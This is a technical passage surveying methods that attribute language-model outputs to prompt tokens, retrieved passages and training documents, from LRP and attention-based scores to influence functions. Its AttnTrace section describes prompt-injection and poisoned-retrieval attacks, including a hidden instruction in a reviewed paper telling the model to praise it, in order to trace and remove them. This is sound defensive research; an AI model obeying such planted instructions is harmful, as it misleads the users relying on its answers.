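A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contribute 6 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of 12 and −2.

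Transformers also contain steps that aren't linear. An activation function, such as the SiLU in many MLP blocks, has one input and one output, so LRP passes all of the output's relevance to the input. A normalisation layer divides each vector by a measure of its size, and LRP treats that divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear.

Attention is harder because it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the prompt. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. It therefore gives a token credit for the information that a head copied from it, but not for its influence on the attention weights. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to one, to the vectors that determined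 them. Conservation fails at the softmax because its outputs are nonzero even when all its inputs are zero.

#### LRP as a modified gradient

Dividing both sides of the linear rule by $z_i$ gives

$$
\frac{R_i}{z_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{R_j}{z_j}
$$

This has the same form as an ordinary backward pass, with $R/z$ in place of the gradient. At the output the relevance equals the logit, so the ratio starts at one. At the bottom, multiplying the ratio by the token's vector gives its relevance. Arras and colleagues use this to turn AttnLRP into input times gradient with a few changes to the backward pass:

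- At an activation function, replace the slope with the output divided by the input.
- Where attention weights multiply value vectors, halve the gradient on both sides. Do the same where queries multiply keys, the step that determines the attention weights.
- At a normalisation layer, treat the divisor as a constant.

The softmax keeps its usual gradient. The LXT documentation page *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* explains the MLP case (LXT is a software library for AttnLRP). At an input of about −1.28, the SiLU function has an output of −0.28 but a slope of zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the neuron no influence. The first change replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.22, so some relevance gets through.

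#### The order of multiplication

The equal split has an odd consequence. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, multiply three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first, and the result is the same. AttnLRP's scores are not:

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
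| Leave-one-out, by setting an input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Input × gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Leave-one-out gives each input the full 24, because setting any one input to zero makes the product zero. Integrated gradients and AttnLRP must divide the 24 among the inputs, and only integrated gradients divides it evenly. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program cannot freely regroup them. You et al. demonstrated the effect in small networks without a softmax and suggested that standard attention may have the same problem.

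They also compared the two versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores, using BERT on sentiment classification. CP-LRP agreed with those scores more closely, mainly because of how it treats the middle and later layers. AttnLRP's rule could help in earlier layers. But AttnLRP had done better than CP-LRP on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of their scores, so the better method depends on the test. It is unclear how far results from BERT carry over to models that write long answers from several passages.

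### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) starts with the vector whose dot product with the final hidden state gives the answer token's logit. It passes this target vector backwards through the model, adjusting it at each layer, until each prompt token has its own target vector $t_i$. The token's score is $x_i \cdot t_i$, where $x_i$ is its input vector. With an ordinary gradient, this score would be input times gradient, so LTP differs from that method only in how it changes the backward pass.

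Jantsch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of path. Content paths carry information, such as the value vectors in attention. Control paths determine how much of that information gets through. They are the queries and keys, which set the attention weights, and the gates in MLP blocks. LTP weights each path so that the weights within a block add up to one. By default, the values get 0.5, the queries and keys get 0.25 each, and an MLP block's content and gate paths get 0.5 each. Like AttnLRP, LTP replaces the slope of the activation function with a ratio and uses the ordinary gradient at the softmax.

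With these default weights, LTP comes very close to AttnLRP. The main difference is that users can change LTP's weights. When a test varied the balance between content and control, token scores for factual completions were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while scores for individual attention heads and neurons were best with about 20%.

LTP doesn't conserve relevance well. On 200 factual prompts, the gap between the summed token scores and the logit averaged 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for input times gradient. The softmax steps absorbed about 2.3% of the relevance per layer, which adds up over many layers.

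### Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method called Grad-ELLM, which looks only at what the model reads at the position where it is about to write the next token. At each layer, the attention output there is a weighted sum of value vectors, $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to $o$, which shows how much each dimension of the output matters. The score of token $i$ at that layer is

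$$
H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}}{\partial o_c}\, v_{i,c}\Big)
$$

Grad-ELLM gives a token a high score if the model attends to it and its value vector raises the logit. It sets negative scores to zero, so it can't identify passages that count against the answer. It then combines the scores from several layers.

Grad-ELLM uses the similarity between the query and each key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of the actual attention weights. This spreads credit more widely than softmax weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens. However, a token that received almost no attention can get credit if it resembles one that the model attended to.

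The method takes 0.32 seconds per movie review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.63 for input times gradient and 6.45 for integrated gradients. But it misses information that reaches the answer indirectly, through other tokens. In the library question, the model might first move the name "Marlow" from passage A to the tokens of passage B, and then read "Norway" from B when it answers. Grad-ELLM would credit B for both steps. A gradient computed back to the token vectors would pass through both steps and reach A.

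### Comparisons from 2026

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a story passage, which requires the wider context. The other dataset, IWSLT2017, contains German talks with English translations. For each method, they replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The results for the larger models include:

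| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Input × gradient | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Gradient norm | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

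One of their three scores was significantly better than the best baseline in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the margins were small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random choice. Integrated gradients did badly on Llama-3.2 3B but performed best on translation with Gemma-3 4B, so the concentration of its scores on early tokens doesn't always make it perform badly.

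Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without using the answer token. They find tokens that affect the prediction as a whole, which works when the answer is a likely output. If you want to know why the model wrote an unlikely word, they may identify the wrong tokens.

The results also depended on the replacement. When Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, the methods ranked in the same order on Llama and Qwen. But on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, all the methods scored 0.80 or 0.81, compared with 0.63 for random choice.

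Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with other methods on factual completions (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD v2.0) and movie reviews (IMDb). They measured how much of the correct token's probability survives when the model keeps only the top-ranked tokens, and subtracted how much survives when it loses them. Higher totals are better. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
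|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input × gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

SQuAD is the closest of the three to context attribution, and LTP barely beat averaged attention weights on it. LTP's lead was larger on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, although averaged attention beat it there with Llama-2-7B. LTP also came first on factual completions with Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison left out AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so we can't tell from it whether LTP is an improvement over AttnLRP.

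The plain gradient was little better than random here, while the gradient norm did far better than random in the *Jacobian Scopes* tests. The two studies used different models and tasks and masked different parts of the prompt. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using five datasets: two of sentiment, one of yes-or-no questions and two of open-ended writing. Their tests equalised how much text each method removed or kept. When the tests removed high-scoring tokens, Grad-ELLM had the best average on Llama, 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up and 0.779 for random scores. On Mistral it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. When the tests kept high-scoring tokens, Grad-ELLM scored below most of the other methods on both models.

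Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from the yes-or-no questions, where scores are several times larger than on the other four datasets. On those four, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and plain attention 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that scored best on the same kind of test for each dataset and model, while most baselines ran with default settings. On this evidence, Grad-ELLM's main advantage over the older gradient methods is speed.

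These comparisons mask tokens, and none of them asks a method to rank several competing passages.

### MIRAGE traces the answer tokens that depend on the prompt

Many words in an answer depend little on the retrieved documents. In "She grew up in Norway", the word "in" would follow "grew up" whatever the passages contained, so tracing it to a source mostly adds noise. MIRAGE, a 2024 method by Qi, Sarti and colleagues for producing citations in retrieval-augmented generation, finds the answer tokens that depend on the documents and then traces only those.

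1. Run the model over its answer twice, with and without the documents in the prompt. At each answer token, compare the two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ by their KL divergence, $\sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, which is zero when they are identical. Keep the tokens where it is large.
2. For each of these tokens, find the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. Take the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities, and score each prompt token by its gradient norm.
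3. Keep the prompt tokens with the highest scores, and cite the documents that contain them.

In the library example, the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.90 with the passages and 0.04 without. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is 2.6. If the probability of "in" is 0.95 with the passages and 0.94 without, its divergence is 0.001, and MIRAGE skips it.

Suppose the model would have written "England" without the passages. The gradient then explains why it wrote "Norway" instead of "England", so a passage that only made "England" less likely can get credit. It wouldn't get credit if the method explained the logit of "Norway" alone. But the gradient's norm has no sign, so a passage that favoured "England" could also score highly.

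The first step can also discard useful citations, because MIRAGE cites nothing for a claim the model learned in training, even if a document supports it.

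## Attention weights and hidden states as scores for passages

A model computes attention weights and hidden states whenever it processes text, so scores built from them don't need a backward pass. The simplest score averages the attention that the answer's tokens give to a passage's tokens, over every layer and head:

$$
\text{attention}(s) \;=\; \frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|\,|s|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}
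$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source token $i$ when the model predicts answer token $j$. The answer has $|Y|$ tokens and the passage has $|s|$. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the score averages over 1,024 heads.

Some versions use only part of the model. *InfoMem* (2026) averages the attention weights across the heads of the last layer and computes two scores for a text. For each answer token, one score sums the weights on all of the text's tokens, and the other takes only the largest weight.

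### The dispute over attention

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they tested simple recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and found that attention often disagreed with gradients about which words mattered. They also often found very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

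Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search varied each weight independently of the parameters that compute it, so it could find weights that the trained model would never produce. They also rejected the assumption that attention must be the only possible explanation to count as one.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and measured the effect. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a weight's size helped predict the effect of removing it, but gradients predicted it better.

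Attention weights are useful for ranking passages if they predict how removing a passage changes the model's output. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention predicted this well for one model and badly for another.

### AT2 learns a coefficient for each head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) replaces the average over heads with a weighted sum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noticed that heads differ greatly in their usefulness for attribution. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini used an article to list the distances of a football player's three field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the article, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated words. When the weights were averaged over all heads, the largest fell on a seemingly arbitrary token.

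For each head, AT2 adds up the attention on a source's tokens and averages this over the answer's tokens. It then multiplies each head's result by a learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$:

$$
\text{AT2}(s) \;=\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \left( \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i \in s} A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j} \right)
$$

Suppose a model had only two heads, and gave these weights to the library passages when it predicted "Norway":

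| Passage | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | AT2 with coefficients 0.9 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.543 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.078 |

The average puts the irrelevant passage C first. AT2 ranks B first, then A, then C, because it mostly ignores the second head.

AT2 learns the coefficients from removals:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them. For each prompt, draw 32 random masks that drop every source token with probability one half.
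2. Block all attention to the dropped tokens, in every layer and head, and compute the probability of a sentence from the response.
3. For each mask, add up the AT2 scores of the tokens that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that, within each prompt, these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the logits of the measured probabilities.

AT2's coefficients start out equal, so training begins from averaged attention. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 responses with 32 masks each. After that, AT2 can score a new answer without removing any passages.

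Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran tests with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries, HotpotQA and two sets of search-engine questions, using 400 examples from each dataset. In a further test, they used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to examine which parts of a model's written reasoning led to its final answer. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS, with both single tokens and sentences as sources.

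AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a baseline that summed the absolute values of gradients. It did about as well as linear surrogates fitted to each answer using many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Training used single tokens as sources, but the coefficients also worked when the sources were sentences.

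AT2 is also fast. Many efficient implementations of attention don't store attention weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them from saved hidden states. Even with this recomputation, AT2 ran more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass on Llama-3.1-8B.

In another test on HotpotQA, the model answered each question again with only the highest-scoring passages in the prompt. This improved its answers, and choosing the passages with AT2 helped more than choosing them with averaged attention or a surrogate fitted with 32 removals.

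The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models, so there is no obvious rule for picking heads without training.

AT2 uses attention weights, which relate to all the words the model might write next, because the model computes them before it picks one. If the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.5 and "England" 0.4, a passage that supports "England" can therefore score highly even when the model writes "Norway". Scores based on the gradient of the chosen word's logit don't have this problem.

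### AttnTrace for long prompts

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) identify two reasons why averaged attention does badly on long prompts. The first is that attention within a passage often concentrates on a few tokens, many of them full stops. They suspect that the model collects information about a sentence at these tokens, and that the weights on other tokens are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

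The second reason is that passages with the same effect split the attention between them. Attention weights come from a softmax, which divides the exponential of each token's raw score by the sum of the exponentials over all tokens. Suppose this exponential is 9 for the key token of a planted instruction, and the exponentials of all other tokens add up to 1. With one copy of the instruction, the key token gets a weight of 0.9, but with five copies, the key token in each gets only 9/46, or about 0.20.

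Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attention weight of any one of $m$ such tokens. The limit is $1/m$ when the tokens' key vectors are identical.

Within a single head, this competition doesn't change the ranking if the raw scores stay the same, because the weights of all the other tokens shrink proportionally. It can change the ranking after averaging over many heads, because those weights may not shrink at all in heads that don't attend to the instruction.

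To reduce the competition, AttnTrace draws 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and scores the passages in each sample separately. If the prompt contains five copies of an instruction, a sample includes two of them on average, which would raise the weight of each copy to 9/19, or 0.47.

A passage's final score is the sum of its scores over the samples, divided by 30. A passage appears in 12 samples on average, but one that happens to appear in 15 gets a higher score than an equally important one that appears in 9. Dividing instead by the number of samples that contain the passage would correct this.

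The tests included the planted instructions from the TracLLM experiments, in prompts from MuSiQue. In other tests, an attacker added five texts to a search database to make the model give a false answer, and the prompt contained 50 retrieved texts. Each method picked five texts. The precision scores with Llama-3.1-8B include:

| Method | MuSiQue, planted instructions | Natural Questions, false texts | HotpotQA, false texts | Seconds per answer, HotpotQA |
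|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate method and much faster than TracLLM. AT2 beat averaged attention at finding instructions but did worse at finding false texts. Wang and colleagues suggest that different tasks may depend on different attention heads, so AT2's coefficients may transfer less well than they did in its own tests.

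In these tests, a planted text counts as correct even if that copy did not influence the answer. A separate check removed the five highest-ranked texts. With three copies of an instruction in each MuSiQue prompt, the removal reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

When an attack needed two texts working together, AttnTrace found 98% of the planted instructions and 99% of the planted false texts. TracLLM found 98% and 91%, and took 16 to 18 times as long.

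AttnTrace can also analyse answers from models whose attention weights are not public, by running the prompt and answer through Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-5's answers on MuSiQue, removing the five top-ranked texts reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. In another example, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace ranked the segment containing the instruction first, in 36 seconds.

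### AttnAttrib uses a single head

Unlike AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head, AttnAttrib uses a single head, chosen by studying how the model copies an answer from its prompt. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the model's circuit for this task, the small set of components that contributes most to performing it.

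They wrote passages with a false answer, such as one that places Seattle's Space Needle in New York. If the model answers "New York", it must have used the passage. They then ran the model on a second prompt with unrelated names and copied one head's output from this run into the first, leaving all other components at their original values. If the probability of "New York" fell, the head had helped produce the answer. Replacing about ten heads together brought the answer's average probability below 0.05.

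AttnAttrib uses one of these heads, chosen because it focused sharply on the answer's words in the passage. In Vicuna-7B, it was head 30 in layer 18. For each answer token, AttnAttrib finds the sentence that contains the head's largest weight, then ranks the sentences by these weights. It collects the weights while the model generates its answer, so it doesn't need another forward pass.

AttnAttrib did better than four alternatives: two ways of asking the model for its source, a text-similarity model and a gradient method. On HotpotQA questions that need only one fact, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 20% higher than theirs. For long answers copied from news articles, removing the sentences it ranked highest also changed the answer's log-probability more than removing those chosen by the alternatives. The comparison did not include AT2, averaged attention or ContextCite.

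F1 was lower for questions that combine several facts. With Llama-3-8B, it was 0.59 for one-step questions, 0.51 for two steps and 0.43 for five. A head that attends to the answer's words would be expected to show this drop, because those words may appear in only one of the passages needed to answer the question.

The same experiments gave clear evidence that attention to a passage can be high even when the passage doesn't determine the answer. Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in some passages with a dash, so the model had to answer from knowledge stored in its weights. The chosen head still attended strongly to the dash. AttnAttrib would therefore cite a passage that hadn't supplied the answer.

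Multiplying the largest attention scores in three of the circuit's layers by ten made the model answer from the passage in 92% of these cases.

### Matching hidden states

A different approach compares the hidden states of the answer with those of the passages. A token's hidden state reflects both the word and the text before it, so a word that the model copied should have a similar hidden state in both places. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

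$$
\cos(h_i, h_j) \;=\; \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\, \lVert h_j \rVert}
$$

Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, use this to trace spans that an answer copies word for word:

1. Run the model once on the documents, the question and the answer, and keep the hidden states from one layer.
2. Mark an answer token as copied if its similarity to some document token exceeds a threshold.
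3. Average the hidden states of each copied span, and find the document tokens most similar to this average.
4. Average the hidden states in windows of text around those tokens, and choose the window most similar to the span.

A passage's score is the highest similarity among its windows. *LAQuer* (2025) applies the method to chosen spans of an answer instead of the whole answer.

The tests measured how often a method identified the passage a span came from. On QuoteSum, which has about three passages per question, Mistral-7B's hidden states gave an accuracy of 90.0%, close to the 90.6% for GPT-4 when prompted to name the source. On VERI-GRAN, which has about 69 passages per question, they gave 77.7%, compared with 62.1% for GPT-4, 68.2% for BM25 and 92.0% for people.

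The second step was less informative on VERI-GRAN. Its best F1 score came from marking nearly every token as copied.

The best layer depended on the task. Layer 0 comes before any attention, and in most of the models tested its vectors depend only on the word itself. It had the highest accuracy on QuoteSum's training questions because it found exact matches so well, but Phukan and colleagues excluded it because it cannot tell two uses of a word apart. When the copied text appeared in several passages, early layers did worse than picking one of those passages at random. Middle layers did best for Llama-70B and Mistral-7B, and later layers did best for Llama-7B and OPT-350m.

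High similarity doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. If the model had learned in training that Edith Marlow grew up in Norway, the "Norway" in its answer could still closely resemble the "Norway" in passage B. If two passages state the fact, both will look similar to the answer, though removing either one might not change it. And passage A may have no words that resemble "Norway", even if the model needed that passage to produce the answer.

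Attention weights are more closely tied to causation, because they determine how much information a head takes from each token. But later components don't always use that information, as when the model answered from knowledge stored in its parameters.

The tests on QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN couldn't have detected this problem because the models whose hidden states the method compared hadn't written any of the answers. People wrote the answers in QuoteSum, and commercial search engines produced those in VERI-GRAN, so the tests measured corroboration.

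### Adding grammar to attention

A token's hidden state contains no information about the words that follow it. Suppose an answer reads "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively." The model hasn't reached "2012" when it computes the hidden state for "one", so that hidden state is hard to match to the passage about 2012.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, fix this with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words. For "one", the parser finds the verb "earned" and the words attached to it, such as "company" and "2012", but leaves out the parallel phrases "two million dollars" and "2013". The method then adds the scores of the words the parser found to the score of "one".

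The scores are attention weights from a single layer just above the middle of the model, averaged over its heads. For each answer token, the method keeps only the two prompt tokens with the most attention and drops any that are far from other selected tokens. This removes many of the stray weights on punctuation. The method then picks the passage with the highest total as the source. Since it doesn't need the upper layers, it can stop the forward pass about halfway.

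Ding and colleagues measured accuracy on the same two datasets, in percent:

| Method | QuoteSum, Llama-2-7B | QuoteSum, Qwen2-7B | VERI-GRAN, Llama-2-7B | VERI-GRAN, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, as in MIRAGE | 72.2 | 71.3 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Averaged hidden states | 77.1 | 80.4 | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| Attention | 81.3 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
| Hidden states of single tokens, with parser | 88.6 | 89.4 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
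| Attention, with parser | 94.0 | 93.3 | 78.2 | 84.6 |

The parser mattered much more than the choice between attention and hidden states. Averaged hidden states did worse here than in the original tests, where Phukan and colleagues reported 87.5% and 77.3% for Llama-7B. Compared with those figures, the new method's lead with Llama is large on QuoteSum but under one percentage point on VERI-GRAN.

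With the parser, the attention method took 54 milliseconds per span on QuoteSum, compared with 85 for hidden states and about 2,900 for gradients. All the spans in these tests were copied from the documents, so the results may not hold for answers that paraphrase their sources.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked passages had a causal effect on answers the models had written themselves. They removed the passage each method ranked first and measured the fall in the span's log-probability. For Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, the fall was 0.81 for a random passage, 4.08 for attention alone, 5.85 for averaged hidden states and 6.17 for attention with the parser. The largest possible fall was 6.41. Hidden-state similarity therefore found influential passages quite well, and better than attention alone.

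However, Ding and colleagues tested only spans that the first step of MIRAGE had identified as depending on the documents. This left out claims that the model could have made from knowledge stored in its weights, where similarity is most likely to mislead. Scores from a different model also worked about as well. Using Llama-2's attention to explain Qwen2's answers gave a fall of 6.18, almost the same as using Qwen2's own. Llama-2's attention can't show how Qwen2 produced an answer, so much of the method's success here probably comes from finding the passage that contains the copied text.

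## Scoring training documents with gradients and activations

Removing sources one at a time is impractical for training data because each removal requires retraining the model. Exact leave-one-out scores for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take 365 million training runs. Removing many documents at a time, as ContextCite does with passages, still requires too much training. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that an accurate linear surrogate for training data may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of retrained models.

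Most methods therefore keep the model as it is and use calculus to estimate what a change in the training data would have done.

### The influence function

Let $L(d,\theta)$ be the loss on document $d$, which is minus the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to its text. Training looks for the parameters that minimise $J(\theta)$, the average loss over all $N$ documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start by giving one document a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The derivation then goes as follows:

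1. With the extra weight, training minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(d,\theta)$.
2. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(d,\theta) = 0$.
3. Changing $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives $H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(d) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$.
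4. The parameters therefore move at the rate $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(d)$.
5. By the chain rule, the answer's log-probability $f$ changes at the rate $\nabla f^\top \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}$.

The loss on the answer, $L(q)$, is $-f$, so the two minus signs cancel:

$$
\text{influence}(d) \;=\; \nabla L(q)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(d)
$$

The document gradient $\nabla L(d)$ shows which parameters training on the document would change, and by how much. The query gradient $\nabla L(q)$ shows which parameters affect the answer. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also makes the answer more likely.

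The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. The more steeply the average loss curves as a parameter changes, the less one document can move that parameter, because moving it worsens the fit to the other documents.

Dividing by curvature can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and the query gradient is (1, 1). One document has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 0.5). Their dot products with the query gradient are 2 and 0.5, so the first ranks higher. Dividing each component of the document gradients by the corresponding curvature changes the dot products to 0.5 and 1, so the second ranks higher.

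Multiplying a document's influence by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing it. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the effect changes linearly with the document's weight. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model is a single number that minimises the average squared distance to them. That number is their mean, 3. The influence function predicts that removing the 6 would lower it to 2.25, but the mean of the other three is 2.

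The derivation also assumes that training found a single best set of parameters. Large models usually have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse or have negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, which rules out negative curvature, and the damping constant $\lambda$ guarantees that an inverse exists.

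With this change, the formula estimates only how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from the document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss larger events in training, such as the formation of new circuits.

### Scores for layers and tokens

The matrix $G$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 billion billion entries. Many methods ignore the curvature that links different layers. The matrix then splits into one block per layer, and the influence becomes a sum:

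$$
\text{influence}(d) \;\approx\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \nabla_\ell L(q)^\top \, (G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} \, \nabla_\ell L(d)
$$

Each term is the score from one layer. The terms also split by token, because of how a linear layer works. Such a layer multiplies each token's input vector $a_t$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at token $t$, the gradient for the weights is

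$$
\nabla_W L(d) \;=\; \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top
$$

The outer product $g_t a_t^\top$ is a table containing the product of each entry of $g_t$ with each entry of $a_t$. For example, if $g_t = (2, -1)$ and $a_t = (3, 1)$, its rows are (6, 2) and (−3, −1). Replacing the document gradient in the influence formula with a single token's table gives that token's score, and the token scores add up to the document's score.

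For a layer without the curvature term, the dot product of a document gradient and a query gradient is

$$
\sum_t \sum_s \,(a_t \cdot a_s)\,(g_t \cdot g_s)
$$

where $t$ runs over the document's tokens and $s$ over the query's. A training token therefore scores highly if its input resembled the query's and the loss called for a similar correction to the output. If either dot product is zero, that pair of tokens adds nothing.

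*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for this kind of attribution, uses the identity to compare gradients without building the full gradient tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the vectors of a 512-token document contain 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full gradient. The full gradient takes less space for documents longer than 2,048 tokens.

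When a document is scored token by token, the score for learning a word falls on the token before it, because the model predicts the word from that position. If passage B from the library example, "Edith Marlow grew up in Norway, the daughter of a shipbuilder", were a training document, the score for learning "Norway" would fall on "in". A token's input vector also contains information from earlier tokens, and its gradient depends on later ones, so its score isn't the effect of deleting that token. Grosse and colleagues found the signs of token scores hard to interpret and used the scores mainly to locate the part of a document that mattered.

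### TracIn follows the training run

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with one training step on document $d$, with step size $\eta_t$:

$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(d, \theta_t)
$$

If the step is small, the loss on the answer falls by about

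$$
L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \;\approx\; \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(d,\theta_t)
$$

Adding this up over all the steps that used $d$ gives the document's share of the total fall in loss. An exact sum would require replaying the whole run, so the practical version sums the dot product over a few saved checkpoints.

The influence function estimates the effect of deleting a document from the training data, so, like leave-one-out, it can give duplicate documents low scores. TracIn instead credits every copy, because each one lowered the loss when the model trained on it.

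Garima and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. For a 240,000-parameter network that recognised handwritten digits, the estimated fall in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual fall. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step calculation better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out.

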